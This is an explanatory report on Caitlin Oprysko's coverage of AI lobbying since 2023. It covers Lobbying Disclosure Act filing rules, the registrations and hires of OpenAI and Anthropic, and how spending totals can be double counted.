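# Caitlin Oprysko's reporting on AI lobbying disclosures and spending since 2023

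## The reporter, the newsletter and the disclosure law

Caitlin Oprysko is an American journalist who covers lobbying in Washington. For several years she wrote Politico Influence, a daily newsletter about the lobbyists whom companies, trade groups and foreign governments pay to influence the federal government. In 2026 she moved to Bloomberg to cover the same subject. During those years artificial intelligence became a major lobbying issue. Most of what she and others have reported about it comes from the public forms that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), which requires federal lobbyists to register and report their clients, issues and money.

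OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Senators held hearings on AI in May 2023, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on it that October, so companies now had rules to shape or prevent. In *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*, Oprysko's Politico colleague Izaguirre listed the American Medical Association alongside Meta, Google and Amazon among the groups lobbying on AI after the May hearings. OpenAI did not lobby Congress until the fourth quarter of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task*.

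### From Politico to Bloomberg

Oprysko joined Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for policy professionals, as a web producer in 2016, after a job on the social media desk of ABC News in Washington. According to Roush (2026), in *Bloomberg hires Oprysko to cover lobbying*, she then worked on a team that tracked legislation, following a farm bill and several spending bills from introduction to the president's desk. She covered breaking news from the 2018 midterms through the 2020 election before moving to lobbying. She was writing the Influence newsletter in April 2023, when AI was only starting to appear in lobbyists' accounts of their work, and still wrote it in March 2026.

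Roush reported on March 24, 2026, that Bloomberg had hired Oprysko, crediting Lachlan Cartwright of Breaker with the news. The hire became public that day, but she may have started on a different date. She had a Bloomberg Law byline by June 24, on *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), so she moved sometime in those three months.

In Influence, Oprysko ranked firms by their total lobbying revenue, whatever the subject. After she changed employers, her June 2026 article used an analysis by Bloomberg Government, the company's policy news and data service, that tried to isolate the revenue related to AI. Joining the two series into one trend line would be misleading because they measure different things.

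### How an edition of Influence comes together

Politico's job advertisement for the newsletter's writer, *Influence Reporter*, describes the beat as "lobbying, money and the unelected power structure in Washington" and lists scoops about K Street, the usual name for Washington's lobbying industry, among the writer's tasks. A typical edition leads with items from new filings or sources, then covers job changes, reception attendees, new political action committees, and finally the day's lobbying registrations and terminations. In the April 21, 2023 edition, Oprysko asked readers for tips, writing, "Flag intriguing filings or other lobbying gossip for me to run down."

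That edition, Oprysko (2023), in *Divided government isn’t slowing down K Street*, is a good specimen because it came out the day after a quarterly filing deadline, when the format changes. Three long tables come first:

- the top 20 firms by lobbying revenue, plus a handful of "other notable firms"
- the top 20 spenders, meaning the companies and associations on whose behalf people lobby
- the ten biggest contracts, each one a single firm's fees from a single client

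Every firm and spender is listed with comparison figures for the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. The year-earlier figure is usually the better comparison, because there is often a rush to finish legislation in the fourth quarter and a lull in the first.

According to a footnote to the firm tables, the firms themselves had verified all the revenue figures except those marked with an asterisk, which Oprysko had estimated from Senate disclosure filings. In April 2023 only Miller Strategies had an asterisk. The verified figures are therefore a little more reliable than totals a reader could add up from the public forms, but they depend on firms confirming their own revenue to a reporter who is about to rank them by it.

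Oprysko interviewed lobbyists for the section after the tables, called "What the numbers mean". In April 2023 they told her that business was as brisk as ever, even though Congress was passing very little. Lobbyists have an obvious interest in saying so, and Oprysko began with the less flattering fact that revenue had dipped at many of the top firms since the previous quarter. AI came up once in that discussion, when Hunter Bates of the law firm Akin Gump mentioned "technology/AI regulation" at the end of a list that began with climate change and defense.

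Many items in Influence summarize other people's journalism, so an item's presence in the newsletter does not make it Oprysko's finding. The same April edition summarized a New York Times story on franchising and an OpenSecrets report on lobbying by the United Arab Emirates, crediting both. The registration list, which ran to more than a hundred entries that day, gives only the registrant and the client. "Mayo Clinic: Mayo Clinic", for example, is a hospital system registering its own staff. The entries don't include the subject of the lobbying, so anyone looking for AI clients has to recognize the name or open the form.

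### Who has to file, and when

Filers use the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate write jointly. The guidance does not have the force of law. The two offices receive the forms and can query them, but the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the law.

Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on "lobbying activities" over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official on the client's behalf, with some exceptions. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and White House staff, senior and political appointees in the agencies, and generals and admirals. Lobbying activities include both these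 contacts and the research and planning behind them.

A person is a lobbyist only if they meet every part of the definition, so a fair amount of work falls outside it. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. The first talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The second spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

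Employers must register on behalf of their lobbyists, and self-employed lobbyists must register themselves. An outside firm files a separate registration, form LD-1, for each client, while an organization with in-house lobbyists files a single registration for itself. Since January 1, 2025, a firm need not register for a client that brings in $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organization need not register if its lobbying expenses come to $16,000 or less. From 2021 through 2024 the limits were $3,000 and $14,000, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*, so the lower limits applied during the first two years of the AI boom. The next adjustment comes in 2029.

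Registration is due within 45 days of when a client hires a lobbyist to make contacts or when the lobbyist makes a second contact, whichever comes first. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for the AI company Anthropic shows the usual gap, with an effective date of November 1, 2025, and a signature dated December 1. A new lobbying relationship can therefore be several weeks old before Influence or anyone else can list it.

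Spending figures appear later, in the quarterly LD-2 reports. Registrants file these within 20 days of the end of each quarter, by April 20, July 20, October 20 and January 20, or the next business day. The Clerk and the Secretary cannot grant extensions. A contract that begins on January 1 will show no dollar figure until about April 20, and Oprysko's quarterly rankings follow that calendar.

### What the forms show about AI

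Each filer picks "general issue areas" from the Clerk of the House's fixed list of 79 codes, which includes tobacco and "Minting/Money/Gold Standard" but not AI. The closest codes are CPI, for the computer industry, and SCI, for science and technology, but AI lobbying can just as easily appear under defense, copyright, health or energy.

Readers therefore have to identify AI lobbying from the free text under each code. Filers complete a separate page for each code, as the Clerk of the House's *Page Two* instructs, and list the specific issues on each page. Fierce Government Relations registered Anthropic under CPI and ENG, the energy code, and listed issues including "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance", export controls and energy permitting. A search by code would have shown only a computer company with an interest in energy, so finding the AI lobbying requires a search of the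 text.

The descriptions vary widely in quality. The news organization ProPublica republishes the filings in a searchable database, where one entry names a bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, and the provisions at stake, while another reads only "Issues related to mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." Some filers have given only a bill number, which the Clerk of the House calls inadequate because a reader should be able to learn the client's issue from the form alone. This also makes AI filings harder to count, since a bare bill number contains no keyword to search for.

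The forms also give the lobbyists' names and any "covered position", meaning a past job as a covered official within the 20 years before the person first lobbied for that client. Reporters can use this information to cover the revolving door between government and K Street, but covered positions are among the less reliable parts of the record. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, checked a sample of 100 quarterly reports from the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. It estimated that at least 21 percent of reports did not properly disclose covered positions, according to State and Federal Communications (2025). Filers did better on the income or expenses they reported, which about 93 percent could support with documents.

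### One total per report

On the quarterly form, *Lobbying Report* (2026), an outside firm reports income, and an organization with its own lobbyists reports expenses. Each filer gives a single figure that covers every issue for the whole quarter. The issue pages that follow list codes, descriptions, agencies and names, but no dollar amounts.

The $4.6 million that Oprysko listed for Amazon in the first quarter of 2023 covered the company's lobbying on all issues, and the disclosure form doesn't show how much of it went to AI. Anyone who wants an AI figure has to estimate it. They can count the full total of every report that mentions AI, which overstates the spending, perhaps wildly for a company that lists thirty issues. Or they can split each total by some rule, such as equal shares per issue, which amounts to guessing how lobbyists spent their time. For a company that makes only AI, the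 full total is a reasonable estimate, though even Anthropic's registration includes infrastructure investment.

Filers also round their totals. They tick a box for amounts under $5,000 and give a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000 for anything above that, so a firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000. That is a large error for a small AI startup with one lobbying firm. The errors mostly cancel across a big firm's client list, but with 100 clients they could in principle add up to half a million dollars. This is one reason to prefer the figures that firms confirmed to Oprysko over her starred estimates.

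Under a second rule, an organization with in-house lobbyists must include in its own total whatever it pays to outside firms, which report the same money as income. Adding the filings together therefore counts that money twice. In the April 2023 tables, for example, the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, ranked third among the top spenders with $8 million, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's $410,000 from PhRMA ranked tenth among the biggest contracts. The $8 million should already include the $410,000. A client with no lobbyists of its own files no quarterly report, so the only way to find its spending is to add up what its outside firms reported.

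Trade association dues create a similar overlap. A member company that files its own reports has to include the share of its dues that pays for lobbying, and the association also reports its own lobbying expenses.

Totals also differ in which activities they cover. The LDA's definition of lobbying leaves out state lobbying and "grassroots" campaigns, which urge the public to contact officials. But the Clerk of the House lets many organizations use the tax code's definitions instead, which include both. An organization that chooses the tax definitions must report its state lobbying, although ProPublica gives state lobbying as an example of spending that some filers include but should not. A box on the form, marked Method A, B or C, shows which definition the filer used.

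## Who registered to lobby on AI, and whom they hired

OpenAI's first lobbying registrations became public in November 2023, a year after the company released ChatGPT. Oprysko led Influence with them. She included details her colleagues already knew about OpenAI's work in Washington that did not match the filings.

### OpenAI's first lobbyists

Oprysko (2023) reported on November 17, in *OpenAI registers to lobby*, that OpenAI had hired the law firm DLA Piper and registered one of its own employees to lobby. She thought the filings might mark a change in how the company dealt with Washington. OpenAI had pushed out its chief executive, Sam Altman, just before she published.

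Tony Samp and Steven Phillips of DLA Piper had been lobbying for OpenAI since October 2. They said they were lobbying on proposals and oversight affecting "the safe development and deployment of artificial intelligence technologies", a description that could cover almost any AI bill. Samp used to work for Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and was the founding director of what Oprysko called the Senate's AI Working Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) calls it the Senate AI Caucus.

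The employee was Chan Park, who joined in October as head of US policy and partnerships and had lobbied on AI research and development since October 3. Park spent eight years on Capitol Hill, where he was an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee. He then lobbied for the firm Monument Advocacy and, from 2019, for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman had testified before a Judiciary subcommittee that May. OpenAI was still advertising for someone to lead its work with Congress.

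The 45-day filing window that opened on October 3 closed on November 17, the day of the edition. DLA Piper's window opened and closed a day earlier. Oprysko was about as fast as a reporter working from filings can be, but by then OpenAI's lobbyists had been at work for more than six weeks.

Citing earlier reporting by her colleague Brendan Bordelon, Oprysko noted that DLA Piper had helped Altman prepare for the May hearing, about five months before the start date on the firm's registration to lobby for OpenAI. Coaching a witness does not by itself oblige a firm to register, because testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact.

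Anna Makanju, who ran OpenAI's policy work at the time, sat behind Altman at the hearing. According to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, she was largely responsible for the company's tour of policymakers after ChatGPT came out. Yet OpenAI had no registered in-house lobbyist until Park. Its Washington campaign began months before the November filings, and in that time Altman proposed a licensing regime for developers of large language models.

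OpenAI rehired Altman on the night of November 21. *How the OpenAI ouster that wasn't is playing on K Street* (Oprysko, 2023) reported the next day that the episode had not made lobbyists feel more urgency about AI. They did expect lawmakers to ask harder questions about how AI companies govern themselves, and some thought regulators might look more closely at OpenAI's ties to Microsoft. A second outside firm, Akin Gump, had begun lobbying for OpenAI on November 21, though the timing may be a coincidence. Akin partner Brian Pomper did not sign the firm's registration until December 22, so for a month the public record showed only one outside firm lobbying for OpenAI.

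### Anthropic and other early entrants

Anthropic hired lobbyists before OpenAI, its larger rival. Oprysko (2024) reports in *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* that the company retained two outside firms in January 2023. Stoney Burke, formerly of Amazon's cloud business, lobbied for it at Aquia Group, and Jed Bhuta did so at Tower 19. Legis1, a website that summarizes filings, dates Aquia's work from March, which would still put Anthropic at least six months ahead of OpenAI.

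Oprysko put the two firms' fees for 2023 at $280,000. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. Neither article explains how its total was calculated.

At least two other AI organizations also registered before OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, has a registration start date of September 11, 2023. C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses and government agencies, had registered itself by July. Oprysko (2023) listed it without comment among about 75 new registrations in *Brownstein still on top as K Street revenues stay solid*. Pomper told her in the same edition, five months before he signed the OpenAI form, that Akin had seen a significant uptick in work on AI and tech regulation.

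The news items in Influence are a poor guide to who was starting to lobby on AI. The November 17 registration list also included Moveworks and SandboxAQ, which both sell AI products, and Oprysko wrote about neither. She had a good reason to pick OpenAI, but a reader who wants to count AI entrants has to go through the lists.

Anthropic registered its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, on March 19, 2024, and Oprysko reported it the next day. The registration gives the same date for the start of lobbying and the signature, and lists "Artificial intelligence policy" as the only issue. Appleton had joined the company the previous fall. An employee can do policy work for months without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist, and the form doesn't show what work she did that winter.

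Both companies then hired steadily:

- **OpenAI** retained Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator from Minnesota, through the law firm Hogan Lovells in January 2024, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI expands lobbying efforts, hiring former US senator*. It also hired Miller Strategies, whose founder, Jeff Miller, is a major Republican fundraiser. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project put OpenAI's payments to that firm at $680,000 for 2023 through 2025, more than it paid Akin or DLA Piper. In April 2026 Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) described a further round of in-house hires from Meta, TikTok and Google.
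- **Anthropic** had four in-house lobbyists by the third quarter of 2025, by Legis1's account. Oprysko counted three new outside firms at the end of that year and three more in the first half of 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to President Trump.

Oprysko presented Anthropic's hires alongside its fight with the Trump administration, which had moved to designate the company a national security threat. The fight is a good explanation for hiring Ballard, but Anthropic was already adding Republican help in 2025. Continental Strategy, a firm founded by Republican lobbyists, started in May of that year, and Fierce Government Relations started in November.

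Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was also tripling its policy team and opening a permanent Washington office, growth that may never appear in lobbying registrations.

The fullest account of lobbying by chip makers and investors is by Kate Ackley and John Woolley of Bloomberg Government, who published it in December 2025, before Oprysko joined the company. Their examples include the chip maker Nvidia, a client of Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a client of Mehlman Consulting. They also identified the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry, as a client of Holland & Knight.

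### The first-time clients of 2026

By 2026, many of the entrants were much smaller. In her June article for Bloomberg Law, Oprysko cited a Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than 100 organizations had hired lobbyists for the first time, including universities, nonprofits, advocacy groups and startups.

Their spending varied widely. Coretsu, a startup that offers AI tools to the government, paid five firms a total of $610,000 in the first quarter. Only Microsoft paid outside firms more for AI-related work. Lucid Bots, a drone manufacturer, paid AxAdvocacy Government Relations $30,000 for little more than a month, having hired the firm at the end of February. Character AI, whose users design AI avatars, paid Hogan Lovells $40,000. Geminus.AI, another first-time client, hired the Vogel Group. Oprysko named only these few, apparently to show the range, and readers can't infer from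 them what a typical newcomer spends.

Many of the newcomers were not focused on a particular bill. Some hired lobbyists to pitch their AI tools to federal procurement officials. Coretsu's founder, Alex Handy, told Oprysko that members of Congress and their staff wanted better technology, which makes Congress itself the prospective customer. Samp had described the same motive a year earlier in a Financial Times interview, which PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* covered. He called the government "a gigantic potential customer" and a "public validator" of new technology. A federal contract is useful to a startup partly because other buyers notice it.

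Others paid lobbyists to keep them informed. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said that companies wanted to "make sure they're not blindsided", and that while the rules were unsettled, "sitting it out is the expensive option." Hoefer has an interest in saying this because he sells lobbying services, but the motive is plausible for a small company with nobody in Washington.

Character AI looks like a more conventional case. Its record in the U.S. Senate database lists the subject as "regulation of artificial intelligence technology." But an unknown share of the 100 newcomers were looking for customers or buying a briefing service, so not all of them were joining the argument over AI rules.

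### Former government staff

Most of the people OpenAI and Anthropic hired had worked in Congress or the White House. The table lists some of them, based on Oprysko's reporting, the registrations and The Hindu's report.

| Lobbyist | Employer | Client | Earlier government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Samp | DLA Piper | OpenAI | Heinrich's House and Senate offices |
| Chan Park | OpenAI | OpenAI | Attorney, Senate Judiciary Committee |
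| Reginald Babin | Akin Gump | OpenAI | Chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer |
| Ed Pagano | Akin Gump | OpenAI | Obama's liaison to the Senate; chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy |
| Casey Higgins | Akin Gump | OpenAI | Policy aide to House Speaker Paul Ryan |
| Norm Coleman | Hogan Lovells | OpenAI | US senator |
| Rachel Appleton | Anthropic | Anthropic | Senate Judiciary Committee; Justice Department; Drug Enforcement Administration |
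| Patrick Clifton | Fierce Government Relations | Anthropic | Special assistant to President Trump, 2017–19 |
| Jake Vreeburg | Fierce Government Relations | Anthropic | National Security Council; policy director, House Republican Conference |
| Adam Hechavarria | Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | Anthropic | Legislative director to Senator Todd Young |

Several AI lobbyists came from the Judiciary committees. Pagano also worked for the Senate committee, and Mary Croghan, another of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists, was a senior Republican aide on the House one. Ackley and Woolley found that, among small firms, several of those with the largest share of revenue from AI work had founders or partners from House Judiciary, including its former chairman, Bob Goodlatte. Carl Thorsen, a former counsel to the committee who now lobbies, pointed out that it handles intellectual property and antitrust,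 both central to AI legislation.

Fierce Government Relations' registration for Anthropic lists word-for-word identical careers for Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick, which looks like a copying error. On these forms, a blank entry for past government jobs can mean that the lobbyist held none, or held one outside the 20-year limit.

Lobbyists say clients are paying for expertise. Bruce Mehlman described his career as "explaining Washington to Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley to Washington." Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof", with congressional offices asking how it applied to finance or farming. Samp has a good claim to expertise, having worked on AI in the Senate before ChatGPT existed, but others have a weaker one. Adam Kovacevich,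 who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Ackley and Woolley that anyone with a background in tech lobbying had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

Most of this teaching comes from the corporate side. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street* that the watchdog group Public Citizen found that lobbyists on AI work overwhelmingly for corporate interests. The industry might hope for the effect Senator Young described in the Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He said that "the more people learn about some of these [AI] models, the more comfortable" they become with the steps the government has already taken. They may become more comfortable because the early fears were exaggerated, or because the people explaining the models preferred light regulation.

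Some critics object to the personal ties. In August, the Revolving Door Project began publishing a list of former Biden officials with links to the industry, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer’s Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) treated OpenAI's hiring of Jessica Schumer, the senator's daughter, as an example of powerful families' involvement with large companies. But *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026) described her job as state policy for the Northeast, which would not by itself require a federal registration. She also had relevant experience of her own, including as chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

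David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda." Appleton's career lends the accusation some support. The outside firms are more politically mixed. Tower 19 and Avenue Solutions are aligned with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner, but every member of Congress named on the registrations of Fierce and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid is a Republican.

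Hiring a former official is good evidence of experience and reasonable evidence of access, since people tend to return calls from old colleagues, but it doesn't show that the access changed a decision. DLA Piper's filings for OpenAI, as collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, list four bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which was sponsored by Samp's former boss, Heinrich. The filings don't establish that Samp called Heinrich's office about the bill, though it would have been natural for him to do so, or that Heinrich changed any of its text.

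Lobbying reports list the agencies that lobbyists contacted but not the officials. Some other records are more precise. Copyright Office rules required OpenAI to write a letter about a private meeting there. OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024) places Park in a 30-minute session with the office's general counsel on May 28, 2024, though this is evidence only of contact.

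The stronger evidence comes from interviews. *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports, citing White House and congressional aides, that officials weighing a move on AI regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before any other outsider and used its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, as a sounding board. In a Politico (2026) article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode tied lobbying to a particular decision, saying that OpenAI's lobbyists had helped persuade California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. Calvin supported such legislation and OpenAI had subpoenaed him, so he is not a neutral source. His example also comes from state politics, which federal registrations are not meant to cover.

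## What the quarterly money reports show

A registration shows that a client has hired a lobbyist, and the quarterly reports show how much the client paid. In the editions of Influence that ranked firms and spenders, Oprysko also asked lobbyists what was behind their revenue, and AI was one of several factors they cited.

### AI in Oprysko's rankings

In Oprysko's April 2023 report, AI came up once, near the end of a list from Akin. In her second-quarter report, published July 21, lobbyists at two of the five top-earning firms mentioned it. Akin's Brian Pomper reported an uptick in AI work, and Loren Monroe of BGR Group told Oprysko that "bipartisan committee work being done on artificial intelligence" was laying the groundwork for legislation. Monroe also gave taxes and ESG (environmental, social and governance) issues as examples.

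This is hard to see in the firms' revenue. More than half of the top firms earned within 3 percent of their first-quarter totals. Holland & Knight's revenue grew by $1.3 million, but Rich Gold, who runs its lobbying practice, attributed much of that to new staff working on the climate, semiconductor and infrastructure laws of the previous Congress.

The large increases in that edition came from companies facing a specific threat. United Airlines' spending rose from $980,000 to $3.6 million in one quarter while it opposed extra long-haul flights at Reagan National Airport. TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, spent a record $2.4 million as lawmakers tried to restrict the app.

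A year later, AI had moved up the list at Akin but was not at the top. In *Prep for November and beyond fuels an election year windfall*, Oprysko and Lippman (2024) reported that the firm's Hunter Bates named government funding, AI and defense as the source of much of its work in July 2024, "but the biggest uptick has come from trade and tax reform". Three-quarters of the top 20 firms earned more than they had a year earlier. Oprysko and Lippman attributed the growth to the Biden administration's push to finish new regulations and an early start to election planning.

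Three editions are too few to establish when AI became a leading line of business, and they depend on what lobbyists choose to mention to a reporter. AI was still not the main topic at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) found that trade and tariffs had dominated the year at a number of firms. Ballard Partners ranked first with more than $88 million, up more than 350 percent, because of its ties to President Trump. The same article described an AI "spree", but a ranking by total revenue can't separate the effect of AI work from that of ties to Trump.

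### Large technology companies and AI developers

The rankings of spenders are more useful because they follow the same companies over time. Meta reported spending $4.9 million in the second quarter of 2023, $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2024 and $5.99 million in that quarter of 2026. Oprysko also printed a comparison figure of $5.4 million for the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT, so Meta's spending rose by about 11 percent over four years. Without the 2022 figure, it would appear to have grown steadily with the AI boom. Amazon's spending fell from $5 million to $4.36 million over the same four years.

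The table compares four large technology companies with the two best-known AI developers. The quarterly figures come from Axios (2023), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), except Microsoft's figure for the first quarter of 2026, which comes from Oprysko. The full-year 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* for the large companies and from Bloomberg Government for the developers.

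| Company | Q3 2023 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.3 million | $17.89 million | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3 million | $13.10 million | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | $9.36 million | nearly $2.4 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | at least $50,000 | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
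| OpenAI | none | nearly $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, the four large companies together added about $1.9 million to their quarterly spending, while Anthropic and OpenAI together added about $3.1 million. Meta alone still spends almost twice as much as those two developers combined. The Next Web's headline slightly overstates their rise, because only Anthropic passed the chip maker Nvidia, which spent $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia.

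The large companies' totals cover so many other issues that they are a poorer guide to AI lobbying than the developers' totals. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

OpenAI at first spent more on lobbying than Anthropic. According to PowerMap (2026), a website that is a weak source by itself, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, when it lobbied only in the last quarter, and $1.76 million in 2024. The 2024 figure, at least, agrees with Bloomberg Government's growth rates for 2025, which imply that OpenAI spent about $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic about $720,000. OpenAI still spent more in the first quarter of 2025, with $560,000 to Anthropic's $360,000. Anthropic spent slightly more over the full year, and in the first half of 2026 it spent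 $3.53 million to OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

Like United and TikTok, Anthropic faced a government threat to its business. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 listed Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", which Axios called the heart of its dispute with the Pentagon. In the second quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Commerce, the Treasury and the White House. But Anthropic's spending had already more than quadrupled in 2025, so the Pentagon dispute explains only the later part of the rise. OpenAI, which had no comparable fight with the Pentagon, also nearly doubled its spending from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

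Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Semafor, 2026). That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million reported a year earlier in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a record and together spent nearly $6 million, according to *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë. They had spent $4.42 million in the second quarter, so their combined total rose by about a third.

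### Counting the same fees twice

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a much higher figure for the same three companies and the same quarter, about $7.5 million. The most likely explanation is that the filings are easy to misread, which is clearest in the figures for early 2026.

Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of that year. In her June article, Oprysko reported that it paid outside firms $490,000 in the same period, the fourth-highest amount of any client. Anthropic's total already includes that $490,000, so adding up every report that names the company gives $2.09 million, which is 31 percent too high.

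OpenAI reported $1 million and paid outside firms $330,000, so the same mistake of adding the two would give $1.33 million, a third too much. Subtracting the fees shows that Anthropic spent about $1.1 million and OpenAI $670,000 on their own staff and other lobbying costs. For both companies, that was about twice what they paid outside firms.

POGO's own percentages make it possible to test whether it fell into the trap. It reported that third-quarter spending was 23 percent higher than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The companies' own reports for that quarter come to $4.42 million:

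- Anthropic, $1.97 million
- Nvidia, $1.25 million
- OpenAI, $1.2 million

That leaves a gap of about $1.7 million. Anthropic and OpenAI paid outside firms a combined $820,000 in the first quarter. A comparison in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* suggests that Nvidia paid its firms about $1 million in 2025, or perhaps $250,000 a quarter. Counting all those fees twice would explain a little under two-thirds of the gap. Anthropic hired three more firms in the first half of 2026, so its fees may well have risen by the second quarter, but whether they rose enough to explain the rest is unknown.

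The third quarter shows a similar gap. POGO counted $7.5 million, while 24 Orë reported nearly $6 million. POGO also counted about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, which leaves some $18 million for 2024 and 2025. The companies' annual totals for those two years add up to only about $14 million. Double counting would produce a recurring gap like this, but POGO may have had another reason to include more money. Its figures are good evidence that spending is rising, but the companies' own totals are a safer measure of how much they spent.

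The Washington Examiner's figures for Anthropic have a smaller problem of the same kind. The paper reports $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million for the fourth. If the Financial Times was right that spending nearly tripled from the first half of 2025 to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, the earlier figure was at least $1.18 million. That would put the 2025 total above $3.4 million, but Bloomberg Government and Axios both report $3.1 million. Added outside fees could account for the difference.

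Totals that include trade associations run a similar risk, because they count some of the members' dues twice unless the analyst subtracts them. One such total comes from Issue One, an advocacy group that campaigns for technology reform. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

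### What K Street earns from AI

Oprysko reported in June 2026, using Bloomberg Government's analysis, that outside lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. Mehlman Consulting earned the most, more than $2.5 million, followed by Invariant.

Bruce Mehlman told Oprysko that AI would remain "the No. 1 issue on my plate for the rest of the decade." His firm has many technology clients, so his workload may not be typical. Two years earlier, the firm ranked eighth on K Street by total revenue, with $7.4 million in a quarter. If its total has not changed much, about a third of its income now comes from clients whose reports mention AI.

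That does not mean AI made up a third of its work. Bloomberg Government explained its method in March 2026, when it published estimates for 2019 through 2025. It searched lobbying reports for a list of keywords and added up the income that outside firms received from clients whose reports matched. If a report mentioned AI alongside ten other issues, the client's whole fee counted. Bloomberg Government acknowledged that such amounts "may not be fully attributable" to AI. It left out reports that companies filed for themselves, which avoided the double counting described above but also excluded most of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend.

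The broad keyword list included "machine learning" and "large language model", but also "robotics", "internet of things", "smart glasses" and several terms for self-driving cars. A company that had lobbied on autonomous vehicles since 2019 was therefore in the series from the start, long before ChatGPT prompted any lobbying.

By that definition, K Street earned almost $420 million from AI-related lobbying between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023. Annual earnings averaged about $30 million before ChatGPT and about $85 million in 2023 and 2024, then rose to almost $130 million in 2025.

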